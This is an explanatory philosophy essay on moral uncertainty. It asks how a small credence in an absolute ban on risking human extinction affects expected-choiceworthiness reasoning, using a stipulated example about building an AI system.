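# Moral uncertainty when one plausible theory forbids any risk of human extinction

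## What does it mean to be unsure about a ban on risking extinction?

Moral uncertainty is doubt about right and wrong that would remain even if a person knew every relevant fact. Factual uncertainty is doubt about how the world is, or about what an act will cause. Weatherson (2014) illustrates the difference with two cases in *Running Risks Morally*. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle. She is fairly sure it holds sweetening syrup, but last week she kept arsenic in a similar one. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has read the biology and the philosophy and concluded that eating steak is permissible, though she isn't certain. A chemist could settle Carla's doubt by testing the bottle, but a test wouldn't settle Martha's. She already knows what the steak is and where it came from, and is unsure how much the cow matters morally.

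The standard answer for Carla is to weigh how likely the arsenic is against how bad it would be. Whether anything similar holds for Martha is a newer question. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) counted only one earlier modern book and fewer than twenty articles that discuss it at length, although Catholic theologians debated a similar question in the sixteenth century.

Some people find it plausible that risking human extinction is always wrong, however large the benefit. Someone who gives this view only a small probability of being true may still wonder how it should affect her choices, such as whether to build an AI system that promises great benefits but carries some chance of ending humanity. If she weighs moral views by how likely they are and how much is at stake if they are true, this one can override all the others.

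### Credence, choiceworthiness and the weighted sum

A credence is how strongly a person believes something, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Martha might have a credence of 0.9 that eating steak is permissible and 0.1 that it is wrong. Choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for an option are according to one moral theory. Some theories only rank options from best to worst. Others also support claims about how much better or worse one option is than another, for example that lying is slightly worse than silence in one situation and far worse in another.

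The best-known rule for combining the two is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, MEC for short: choose the option whose choiceworthiness, averaged over theories by credence, is highest. For an option A and theories T₁, T₂ and so on,

EC(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A),

where C(Tᵢ) is the person's credence in theory i and CWᵢ(A) is the score that theory i gives to A.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives an example in which a woman can avoid a trivial social awkwardness by lying. She has a credence of one third in Kantian deontology, on which lying breaks a strict duty, and two thirds in classical utilitarianism, on which the right act is whichever produces the most happiness. Baker picks the scores only for illustration.

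| | Kantian deontology (1/3) | Classical utilitarianism (2/3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

Telling the truth gets (1/3)(10) + (2/3)(1) = 4, and lying gets (1/3)(−100) + (2/3)(2) = −32. So she should tell the truth, even though she thinks it twice as likely that she ought to lie, because the options differ by 110 points on the Kantian view and by only one point on the utilitarian view. With Baker's scores unchanged, truth-telling still scores higher until her credence in the Kantian view falls below 1 in 111, or about 0.9%.

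The sum makes sense only under two conditions, both of which *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) assumes in defending the rule. First, each theory has to supply quantities, since a bare ranking gives nothing to multiply. Second, the quantities have to be comparable across theories, so that there is a fact about whether a Kantian's hundred points outweigh a utilitarian's one. Philosophers call such a comparison intertheoretic. Nothing in Kant or Bentham obviously provides a basis for one, and this causes much of the trouble with the ban.

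Factual doubt fits into the same framework. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, who goes on to reject the rule, writes it with a second sum inside the first:

IE(A) = Σᵢ P(Tᵢ) Σⱼ P(Oⱼ | A) Vᵢ(Oⱼ).

The inner sum weights the value that one theory assigns to each possible outcome Oⱼ of the act by that outcome's probability. The outer sum then averages the results over theories. A theory's score for a risky option can therefore already include the risk.

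### Should moral doubt affect choice at all?

MacAskill and colleagues give two cases to support the claim that moral uncertainty should affect our choices. In one, Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto, and she would enjoy them equally. She finds it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral weight, but she takes seriously the view that it does. The risotto is better if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't. Ordering the foie gras therefore seems to be some kind of mistake, which makes sense only if her uncertainty affects what she should do.

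In the other case, Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. Giving it all to Anne brings her to a welfare level of 50. Giving it all to Charlotte brings her to 100, and splitting it brings both to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. If it counts for nothing, the three options are worth 50, 0 and 49. If it counts in full, they are worth 50, 100 and 98. Averaging gives 50 for Anne, 50 for Charlotte and 73.5 for the split. Yet splitting is slightly wrong on both views, so the sense in which Susan ought to split can't be the one either theory uses. MacAskill and colleagues take it to be a separate "ought" that is relative to her doubts, and they leave open whether to call it moral or rational.

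Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, denies that a person's moral credences usually bear on what she should do. If they did, she argues, someone certain of a false and cruel morality would be blameless for acting on it, because he would be doing what he should given his state of mind. Harman thinks he is blameworthy. On her view, Actualism, what a person should do usually depends on her non-moral beliefs and on whichever moral theory is in fact true. In her example, Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to some conservative speeches, he has a credence of 10% that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, he should break his promise according to a sum of moral values weighted by his credences. Harman thinks he should teach her, and that Sue could fairly resent him if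 he refused.

Bob's case resembles the ban's in that a view he mostly disbelieves carries enormous stakes, and it is hard not to side with Sue. It is less clear how widely the general argument applies, because it needs the premise that being in the grip of a false moral view is no excuse. Harman defends that premise but does not claim to establish it.

Weatherson agrees that Carla must leave the syrup out, but holds that Martha does nothing wrong in running her risk. He argues against the simplest principle that would condemn her, that it is wrong to take an option that might be wrong when another is certainly permissible. Suppose Martha is certain of that principle and almost sure that steak is fine. She can then deduce that steak is wrong for her, so she can't have the doubt the principle was meant to address. Weatherson also objects to the motive. Someone who skips the steak only to avoid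 wrongdoing, and not out of concern for cows, displays what philosophers call moral fetishism. Hedden agrees, and adds that if basic moral truths are knowable by reflection alone, everyone has a kind of access to them that Carla doesn't have to the contents of her bottle.

The separate "ought" in Susan's case answers the point about coherence, since Martha may think that eating steak is probably permissible and still think it unwise to order it. On motive, MacAskill and colleagues reply that a decent person cares both about the animals and about whether she is doing wrong. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, goes further and argues that the quality of someone's motives has no bearing on whether the norm she follows is true, which seems right. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, responds to Harman by appealing to epistemic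 credences, the ones a person ought to have rather than the ones she happens to have. Bob's 10% credence would then count only if it were reasonable.

If Harman or Weatherson is right, a small credence in the ban makes no difference to what anyone should do. The ban binds people if it is true, however little they believe it, and is irrelevant if it is false. This resolves the problem quickly, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose without knowing whether the ban is true.

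### What the ban forbids

The ban is an absolutist theory because it forbids any act that adds to the risk of human extinction, whatever the benefit. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach studies theories of this type through a case in which the lasting torture of one innocent child would secure a whole society's happiness. Many people refuse the torture without asking how large the society is. But refusing torture that is sure to happen doesn't determine whether to accept a 1% chance of it, so an absolutist needs a further rule for such risks.

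A rule against causing human extinction could forbid only acts that are certain to cause it, but it would then forbid almost nothing, because almost nothing is certain. It could instead forbid acts whose risk exceeds some threshold, but small risks can add up past it. With a threshold of 5%, the rule would allow five projects that each carry a 2% risk of extinction. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one project causes extinction is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The ban forbids any added risk, which makes the threshold zero. Lee-Stronach calls the general version of this rule Positive Probability and rejects it, because every act has some chance of violating some constraint and the rule would leave people unable to do anything. A ban on extinction risk is narrower, since baking a cake doesn't plausibly endanger the species, though it would be harder to show that baking one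 adds exactly zero risk.

A ban on adding extinction risk can be flat, treating every added risk as equally forbidden, or graded, treating larger risks as worse. Both versions require a risk-free option when there is one. If someone must add either a 2% or a 10% risk, the flat ban gives no reason to prefer either, while the graded ban requires adding 2%. Lee-Stronach's requirement of Moral Dominance favours the graded ban. This requirement implies that when someone must choose between two acts that are otherwise equally good, only the less wrongful one is permissible. One way to meet it is lexical priority, under which avoiding wrong always outranks doing good, and the amount of good only breaks ties.

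The ban as defined here forbids imposing a risk of extinction. A different theory treats extinction itself as infinitely bad. Suppose an asteroid has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity and a billionaire could pay to deflect it. If extinction is infinitely bad, her not paying is as grave as building a machine with a 5% chance of killing everyone. But not paying doesn't violate the ban, because it doesn't add to the danger.

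People shift from judging the act to judging the outcome partly because the weighted sum requires a number. Hedden shows why no finite number can represent an absolute ban, using a theory that forbids any risk of murder, even for the sake of a likely rescue. On that theory, a gamble between murder and rescue is worse than doing nothing, however small the chance of murder. This violates Continuity, a standard axiom of decision theory, which requires some probability at which the gamble and doing nothing are equally good. A ban on risking extinction violates it too. If doing nothing scores 0, the benefits of a risky technology 100 and extinction minus one million, then a gamble on the technology beats doing nothing whenever the chance of extinction is below about 1 in 10,000. A larger penalty lowers that threshold, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. Hedden notes that one could drop the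 axiom and assign minus infinity, but the absolutist theory would then swamp the others.

Lee-Stronach thinks that absolutists never needed infinite values. These come from assuming that each morally relevant feature of an act contributes the same amount whatever accompanies it. Absolutists can deny this and hold that good achieved through a grave wrong counts for little or nothing, so that a torturer gets no credit for the happiness the torture produced. They then don't have to claim that a life, or the species, has infinite worth.

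### Believing it a little

Someone can find this ban too strict and still be unable to dismiss it. She may share the refusal in the torture case and see no clear reason to abandon it when everyone would be a victim. She may also think the paralysis objection is decisive, or nearly so. MacAskill and colleagues give three general reasons for keeping some credence in views one rejects. Ethics is difficult, and one mistake in a long chain of judgments can change the conclusion. Equally thoughtful people disagree. People are also overconfident. In the cited studies, subjects who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time.

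That last figure doesn't show that the ban has a 30% chance of being true when someone is 98% sure it is false. The studies used questions with checkable answers, and MacAskill and colleagues extend the lesson to ethics by analogy. The lesson supports caution about giving the ban a credence of zero, because no later argument could then raise that credence if the person updates in the standard way. It doesn't determine which credence above zero is right, and 2% is as defensible as 0.1%.

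### The running example

Suppose a decision-maker has three options for an advanced AI system. She can Proceed at once, which adds 10% to the risk of human extinction. She can Delay for safety work and build later, which adds 2%. Or she can Never build it, which adds nothing. She divides her credence among three theories. All the numbers in this example are stipulated, and the risks are not estimates of the danger from real AI.

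| Option | Added extinction risk | Present-people welfare (credence 60%) | Future-generations theory (credence 38%) | The ban (credence 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10% | 100 | 0 | Forbidden |
| Delay | 2% | 70 | 100 | Forbidden |
| Never | 0% | 0 | 50 | Allowed |

On the present-people theory, only the welfare of people alive now counts. They gain most from having the technology soon, and Proceed's score of 100 already accounts for the risk to their own lives. On the future-generations theory, everyone who might ever live counts, so a 10% chance of losing them all puts Proceed last. Delay comes first because it secures the benefits at much lower risk. For now, we treat both sets of scores as points on one common scale.

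If we set the ban aside and weight the two welfare theories by credence, Proceed gets 60 points (0.60 × 100), Delay gets 80 (0.60 × 70 + 0.38 × 100) and Never gets 19 (0.38 × 50). Delay wins comfortably, even though she thinks the theory that ranks it highest is probably false.

She could skip the arithmetic and follow the theory she believes most, which would mean Proceed. MacAskill and Ord object that this makes the answer depend on how one divides moral views into theories. Suppose she notices that "present-people welfare" covers two slightly different doctrines, which agree about this choice but differ about another, and gives each 30%. The future-generations theory, at 38%, is now the one she believes most, so she should Delay, even though nothing about AI or extinction has changed. Splitting the theory doesn't change the weighted sum.

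The last column of the table is harder to use because it contains two words where the other columns contain numbers, and "forbidden" can't be multiplied by 0.02.

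## Why does one absolute theory settle the whole calculation?

The natural way to represent "forbidden" as a number is minus infinity. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, was the first to raise the problem this causes. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate it with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms one person. Doug has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which saving the ten scores 10 and the lie scores −0.01. He has 1% credence in an absolutist theory, on which saving lives is also good and saving more is better, but no number of lives saved can make up for a lie.

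| | Utilitarianism (99%) | Absolutism (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 9.99 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Don't lie | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lie has an expected value of 0.99 × 9.99 + 0.01 × (−∞). The first term is about 9.89, the second is minus infinity, and no finite gain offsets an infinite loss. By this calculation, Doug should let ten people die rather than tell a lie that he is 99% sure he ought to tell.

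A tiny credence in a moral theory should have a tiny effect as long as the theory's stakes are limited. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, mentions the view that torturing babies for fun is always obligatory. Someone who refuses to give any moral view a credence of exactly zero must give this one a little, but Tarsney thinks the resulting reasons may be too weak to be worth counting. Once a theory's stakes are infinite, a tiny credence in it no longer guarantees a tiny effect.

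### The running example with an infinite penalty

Suppose Proceed and Delay each score minus infinity under the ban, and Never scores 0. The sums below, like the others in the running example, use its assumed numbers and don't come from any of the cited works.

- Proceed: 0.60 × 100 + 0.38 × 0 + 0.02 × (−∞) = −∞
- Delay: 0.60 × 70 + 0.38 × 100 + 0.02 × (−∞) = −∞
- Never: 0.60 × 0 + 0.38 × 50 + 0.02 × 0 = 19

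Delay led Never by 61 points without the ban, but Never wins once the ban is included. Lowering her credence in the ban doesn't change this. Suppose she gives it a credence of one in a million and divides the rest between the two welfare theories in the same proportion as before. Never's score rises to about 19.4, but the other two options stay at minus infinity, because any positive number times minus infinity is minus infinity. Never therefore wins at any credence above zero.

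The size of the risk also makes no difference. Under a flat ban, the penalty applies to any act that adds risk, whatever the amount. The result is the same if the penalty applies to extinction itself and the theory weights it by the chance of extinction. With credence p in the theory and added risk r, the theory contributes p × r × (−∞), which is minus infinity whenever both p and r are above zero.

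So Delay's score wouldn't change even if she extended the delay until the added risk fell to one in a billion, or learned that the system would cure every disease. Tarsney points out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that an option with a tiny chance of breaking an absolute rule gets the same expected score as one that is certain to break it, because both scores are infinite. A graded ban is supposed to favour Delay over Proceed when Never isn't available, but it can't if the options are scored this way.

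### Lexical pairs give the same verdict

We can also represent the ban without infinity, whose odd arithmetic might seem to produce the verdict. Each option gets a pair of numbers, the first recording violations of the ban and the second recording welfare. The second number matters only when options tie on the first, which is lexical priority in numerical form.

Let a flat ban enter −1 for any option that adds risk, and let a graded ban enter the risk itself with a minus sign, so −0.10 for Proceed and −0.02 for Delay. Neither adds anything to the second number. Weighting by credence then gives:

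| Option | With a flat ban at 2% | With a graded ban at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | (−0.02, 60) | (−0.002, 60) |
| Delay | (−0.02, 80) | (−0.0004, 80) |
| Never | (0, 19) | (0, 19) |

Never still wins in both columns because its first entry is zero and the others are negative. Even at a credence of one in a million, Delay's first entry under the flat ban is −0.000001, so Delay still loses. The pairs do fix the ranking of the forbidden options. If Never weren't available, Delay would win outright under the graded ban, and under the flat ban it would tie on the first entry and win on welfare.

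Baker finds the same result with a third device, the surreal numbers, which the philosophers Chen and Rubio proposed for infinite payoffs. These include an infinite number ω that behaves more like an ordinary number, in that half of ω is less than ω and ω plus one is more. If extinction scores −ω on the graded ban, Proceed gets 60 − 0.002ω and Delay gets 80 − 0.0004ω, so Delay beats Proceed, as it should. But even a tiny fraction of ω is larger than every finite number, so Never's finite score of 19 beats both.

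All three devices assume that the welfare theories concern a lesser kind of value, no amount of which can matter as much as a violation of the ban. That assumption need not hold for the future-generations theory, which also treats extinction as a catastrophe.

### A large finite penalty can do it too

No finite score represents an absolute ban faithfully, for the reason Hedden gives. But a theory can settle the calculation without being absolute. Suppose a similar theory gives a finite penalty of M points to any act that increases the risk of extinction. Delay then scores 80 − 0.02M and Never still scores 19, so Never wins when 0.02M exceeds 61, or when M is above 3,050. In general, the theory settles the calculation when the credence in it times its penalty exceeds the expected gain from ignoring it.

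A penalty of 3,050 is about thirty times the largest difference on either welfare theory. That ratio is not extravagant, since in Baker's case of the white lie the stakes on the Kantian view were 110 times those on the utilitarian one. At a credence of one in a million, M would have to be about 62 million, which may still be reasonable given how bad extinction might be.

If the penalty is finite, credence and risk matter again. Suppose the theory assigns a penalty of M points to extinction and weights it by risk. Delay then loses only 0.02 × 0.02 × M points, and Never wins only if M is above 152,500. If M is ten million, Never wins until safety work brings Delay's added risk below about 0.03%, assuming the welfare scores stay the same. A finite theory also has no strict veto, because for any given M the other theories prevail if credence in it is low enough. But if M is large enough, it can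 still decide the verdict at credences that most people would round to zero.

Baker's illustration has two theories and two acts, Φ and Ψ. The agent's credence is 0.99999 in the moderate theory and 0.00001 in the other.

| | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ | 10 | 5 | about 10 |
| Ψ | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 |

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires Ψ, although she is all but certain that she ought to choose Φ. With these scores, Ψ has the higher expected choiceworthiness as long as her credence in the fanatical theory is above 1 in 200,000. Baker calls this finite fanaticism and compares it to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment Pascal's Mugging. A mugger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for a wallet, and his victim hands it over because the reward, multiplied by the tiny chance that he is honest, is worth more than the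 wallet. In the moral case, a theory with enormous stakes plays the mugger's role.

A small M would help, but it is hard to see what would keep it small. Baker describes what he calls amplifications. For example, we can multiply all of a moral theory's scores by a thousand. The new theory ranks every option as the old one did and gives the same explanations, so we can't tell the two apart by the usual tests of a moral theory, which are its verdicts in particular cases and its explanatory power. Suppose the decision-maker splits her 2%, with 1.9% on a version of the theory where M is 100 and 0.1% on one where M is 100,000. The first version takes 1.9 points off Delay and the second takes 100. Delay falls from 80 to −21.9, and Never wins because of a theory in which she has only 0.1% credence. This argument assumes that a theory and its amplification really differ, which requires a scale of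 choiceworthiness independent of any particular theory. MacAskill and colleagues accept such a scale, and Baker grants it for the sake of argument. Someone who rejects it won't think there are two theories to split her credence between.

### Is infinity a fair picture of an absolute rule?

An absolutist may object, with some force, that nobody who believes in absolute rules has infinities in mind. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) define an absolutist theory as one that prohibits every action of a certain kind, where being of that kind depends on the action itself and not on how it compares with the alternatives. The last condition excludes classical utilitarianism, which always forbids doing less good than one could, but only because a better option was available. The definition does not mention any quantity, infinite or finite.

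Smith and Jackson use a case about two skiers to argue that absolutism has no adequate way to handle uncertainty. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him. Your theory requires you to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others but absolutely forbids killing innocent people, even when they are a danger. You don't know whether either skier realizes what he is doing. Forbidding every risk of killing an innocent person is too strict, and forbidding only violations that are certain is too lax, so the theory needs a threshold for the chance of innocence. But the chance that each skier is innocent may fall just below the threshold while the chance that at least one of them is innocent lies above it. You would then be required to shoot each skier but forbidden to shoot both. And if you could hit both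 with one bullet, the theory would seem to forbid that shot but permit shooting them separately.

Assigning minus infinity to a violation avoids the inconsistency by adopting the strictest view, which forbids any act that has any chance of a violation. It is therefore a fair model of an absolutist who already holds that view. The ban in the running example is this strict by definition. But a real person's 2% credence may rest on a vaguer conviction, such as that nobody may gamble with everyone's life for gain. That conviction is compatible with several theories of risk, and it isn't obvious that her whole 2% should go to the most extreme of them.

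Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, argues that absolutist theories in general specify what matters, such as life or liberty, but leave open their mathematical form, meaning the logical relations between those considerations. Lee-Stronach thinks critics have supplied that form themselves. An absolutist could choose lexical pairs, which lead back to the veto. Another option, from Lee-Stronach's later article, is to cap how much good can count when it competes with a wrong. Suppose causing extinction scores −100 and the benefits obtained by causing it can never count for more than 90. Causing extinction for certain is then always wrong, however large the benefits. But a 2% risk of it subtracts only 2 points, which the benefits of a useful technology could easily exceed. This theory is absolute about certain extinction, uses only finite numbers, and at 2% credence takes 0.04 points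 off Delay. It also permits risks the ban was meant to prohibit, so someone drawn to the ban may not recognize it as her view. And its defenders have to explain why one person's benefit should count for less because other people benefit too.

Tarsney keeps the infinities but doesn't take them literally. In the model he borrows from Colyvan, Cox and Steele, breaking an absolute duty scores minus infinity and keeping one scores plus infinity. He observes that a Kantian's reason for not lying isn't that lies contain an infinite quantity of badness. The infinities only mark the bottom and top of the scale, and he thinks a bare ranking or a set of pairs would work equally well in his argument. He replaces averaging with stochastic dominance, a decision rule that rejects an option if some alternative is at least as likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach at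 least one level.

Tarsney's example is a man with tickets to a big game who may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. Going to the game is worth 20 points and painting is worth 5, unless he promised. If the chance that he promised is 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, so dominance requires him to paint. If it is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of reaching 20 points and painting only 49%, so dominance no longer rules out the game. Tarsney applies the same reasoning to doubt about moral principles. In the running example, if obeying the ban counts as keeping an absolute duty, dominance would require Never only if credence in the ban were at least 50%. At 2%, it does not rule out Delay. The infinite values are the same as before, so the veto must come from combining them with averaging.

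Tarsney admits that this escape looks too generous for serious constraints. He grants that a judge shouldn't stop worrying about punishing an innocent person just because the chance of innocence is 49%. An absolutist who was certain that causing extinction is wrong would find the same threshold intolerable if it let her run a 49% risk of causing it. Tarsney replies that he has only established a minimum, to which other principles of caution could be added, though he suspects that rationality requires nothing more.

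*Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023), which proposes training AI systems to obey absolute constraints, offers a stricter compromise. It starts from lexical pairs but rounds the first number, so that driving to the supermarket, with its slight chance of killing someone, doesn't count as a violation. It rounds the expected weight of the violation, not its probability, so a small chance of killing a billion people doesn't round to zero as easily as the same chance of killing one. A 2% risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, which no sensible rounding would reduce to zero. If the decision-maker rounds within the theory before weighting it by her credence, Delay's first number stays negative and the veto remains. Some absolutists can therefore accept everyday risks while still forbidding the extinction risk.

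### The case for accepting the verdict

Ross considers accepting the conclusion, which he calls Pascalian after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to wager on God. MacAskill and colleagues reject it, partly because infinite values on the other side would leave the sums undefined. But there is a serious defence of the view that tiny probabilities of enormous stakes should sometimes decide what we do.

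Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) begins with a donor who has $2,000. She can buy bednets that are certain to prevent one death from malaria, or she can fund speculative research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the distant future. Her gift to the research would have a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives to exist. Expected value favours the research even if the odds are 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and even if the bednets would save a billion people. Wilkinson finds this strongly counterintuitive, but he still defends a general principle that he calls Fanaticism. It holds that for any probability above zero and any modest value v, there is some finite value V so large that a chance of V at that probability is better than a certainty of v.

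Wilkinson's arguments for Fanaticism don't assume that we should maximize expected value. The simplest assumes that it is always an improvement to accept a slightly lower chance of a good in return for making the good vastly greater. If we start with a guaranteed benefit and each trade cuts its probability by one percent of the current value, the chance falls below one in a million after about 1,375 trades. If every trade was an improvement, the last gamble is better than the guaranteed benefit. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must refuse one of the trades, and it is hard to say which one or why. Wilkinson adds that opponents of Fanaticism will have to let their choices depend on remote events that the choices can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

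Wilkinson doubts the intuition that all this is absurd because he thinks people are poor judges of small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings weaken the appeal to intuition but don't show that the intuition is wrong, because people who mistakenly neglect a 1% chance aren't necessarily mistaken to neglect one chance in 10¹⁰⁰.

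Even if Wilkinson is right, his principle doesn't by itself support Never. It concerns chances of good outcomes on a single scale of value. To apply it to the ban, one must extend it to penalties, treat credence in a moral theory like the probability of an event, and show that the ban's penalty is enormous on a scale it shares with the other theories. The principle also doesn't inherently favor the ban, so someone who accepts that enormous stakes should decide still has to work out which theory has the larger ones. Wilkinson mostly works with totalism, on which value grows without limit as more happy lives exist, and the future-generations theory may well have a similar structure. If its scores were a thousand times larger, Delay's lead over Never would grow from 61 points to 19,042, and a finite version of the ban would need a penalty above 952,100 to prevail, up from 3,050.

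## What happens when every option carries some infinite stake?

Under the infinite calculation, the best option is Never only because it is the one option without an infinite penalty. But someone who gives the ban a little credence because she can't rule it out also can't rule out absolute theories that forbid Never. One is an absolute duty to rescue, on which nobody may withhold a technology that would save lives. Another is a divine command to heal the sick by every available means. MacAskill and colleagues make this point about Doug, whose lie would save ten lives. In any realistic version of his case, he should also have some credence in a view on which failing to save the ten is absolutely wrong, so telling the truth scores minus infinity, just as lying does.

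Suppose the decision-maker in the running example gives the duty to rescue a credence of 1% and takes it from the present-people theory, which falls to 59%. The duty forbids Never but allows Proceed and Delay, since both end with the system in use. With minus infinity for a violation and 0 otherwise, the sums are:

- Proceed: 0.59 × 100 + 0.38 × 0 + 0.02 × (−∞) + 0.01 × 0 = −∞
- Delay: 0.59 × 70 + 0.38 × 100 + 0.02 × (−∞) + 0.01 × 0 = −∞
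- Never: 0.59 × 0 + 0.38 × 50 + 0.02 × 0 + 0.01 × (−∞) = −∞

All three options tie. She has twice as much credence in the ban as in the duty, but 0.02 × (−∞) and 0.01 × (−∞) are both −∞. The options would still tie if she cut her credence in the duty to one in a billion. Any credence above zero in the ban was enough to rule out an option, and for the same reason any credence above zero in a rival theory with infinite stakes is enough to prevent that.

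A tie at least leaves her free to pick, but the result is worse if the theories also attach infinite value to doing right, as a religion does when it promises heaven. Never then gets plus infinity from the ban and minus infinity from the duty, while Delay gets the reverse. Infinity minus infinity is undefined. Adding 1 to infinity gives infinity, so if the difference were 0, it would also have to be 1. MacAskill and colleagues think everyone faces this problem with every choice, because for any option, some theory with non-zero credence makes it infinitely wrong and another makes it infinitely right. They write that this "simply breaks MEC", which then gives no answer even on whether Carla should keep the unmarked bottle out of her cake.

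An absolutist might answer that absolute duties to act are much less plausible than absolute prohibitions. A person can always refrain from lying or from building a machine, but nobody can rescue everyone, so absolute duties to rescue would constantly conflict. This is a good reason to give such duties a lower credence, but not a credence of zero, and with plain infinities only a credence of zero would make a difference.

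### The precedent in Pascal's Wager

Pascal's Wager has the same weakness. Diderot objected in the eighteenth century that there may be more than one god to consider, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. A machine that gave everyone infinite pleasure, whatever they believed, would also be a rival source of infinite value.

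*Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) argues that the Wager fails even with a single god. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected value as wagering outright. The same is true of wagering only if a lottery ticket wins, or of going for a beer, since a beer drinker has some chance of ending up a believer anyway. Every act therefore ties for best. Pascal's argument was attractive because the size of the probability made no difference, but Hájek shows that this is also why it fails.

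The option Never could also score minus infinity without any rival theory. A person who decides today not to build the system has some chance of changing her mind next year, and the ban might put an infinite penalty on every chance of an eventual violation. An absolutist can avoid this result by judging each decision separately, so that only next year's decision to build would be wrong.

Theories without absolute rules can also create infinite stakes. Baker points out that if value grows with total welfare, a world containing infinitely many happy people is infinitely valuable. The future-generations theory may value welfare this way, and she gives it 38%, not 1%. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, note that if the universe contains infinite value, many theories that count everyone's welfare equally seem to imply that no available option is better than any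 other. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, goes further and argues that expected choiceworthiness is undefined even on extremely minimal definitions of a moral theory.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that factual doubt raises the same problem. Even someone certain of her ethics should give some credence to a heaven that admits only churchgoers, and then her expected values break down too. They think that whatever solves the problem for factual doubt will probably solve it for moral doubt. This defends MEC against the charge that it is uniquely defective, but they admit that no wholly satisfactory solution exists.

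### Extinction risk that remains without AI

So far the running example has counted only the risk that each option adds. Humanity also faces extinction risks from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, and an advanced AI system might reduce them. Suppose these other risks total 5% if she never builds the system and 1% if she builds it, now or later. We keep the welfare scores the same and ignore the small overlap between the two kinds of risk.

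| Option | Risk from the system | Risk from other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Delay | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Never | 0% | 5% | 5% |

The ban's verdict doesn't change, because it forbids imposing a risk of extinction. Delay still imposes a 2% risk, while Never imposes none, since she doesn't cause the 5% risk that remains. Unless she also gives credence to a rival such as the duty to rescue, the ban's infinite penalty falls only on building, and Never still ranks highest.

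By contrast, the theory that treats extinction itself as infinitely bad can't rank the options once we include the risks she doesn't cause. Every option then leaves some chance of extinction, so every option scores minus infinity. Never won under this theory earlier only because the sum left out those risks.

Counting background risk can reverse the verdict even when the penalty is finite. With a penalty of ten million points on extinction, Never won the earlier calculation easily. When total risk is counted, Delay loses 0.02 × 0.03 × 10,000,000 = 6,000 points and Never loses 10,000. Delay now wins by 4,061 points, including its 61-point lead before the penalty.

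"Adds to the risk" can therefore mean either raising the net risk or imposing a risk. If the ban applies to net risk, Delay is allowed, because it lowers the total from 5% to 3%, and only Proceed is forbidden. Someone moved mainly by how terrible extinction would be should welcome this reading, but someone who holds that nobody may gamble with everyone's life will probably reject it, since she objects to the gamble even when it improves the odds. Below, the ban still forbids imposing a risk.

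### Comparing the chances of infinite outcomes

Hájek discusses the philosopher George Schlesinger's rule for breaking ties in Pascal's Wager. When several acts have infinite expected value, Schlesinger proposes choosing the one that makes the infinite prize most likely. Baker considers a more general rule, which picks the option with the highest probability of an infinitely good result minus the probability of an infinitely bad one.

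When her credence in the duty to rescue is 1%, Proceed and Delay each have a 2% chance of being infinitely wrong and Never has a 1% chance, so Never wins. If we raise that credence to 3%, again taking the increase from the present-people theory, Never's chance of being infinitely wrong rises to 3%. Proceed and Delay then tie for the lowest chance at 2%, and the welfare scores break the tie in favor of Delay.

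This restores a ranking, but the 97% credence she initially had in the two welfare theories did not affect whether Never won. That depended on whether she believed the ban slightly more than the duty, and few people could say with confidence whether their credence in a view they reject is 1.9% or 2.1%.

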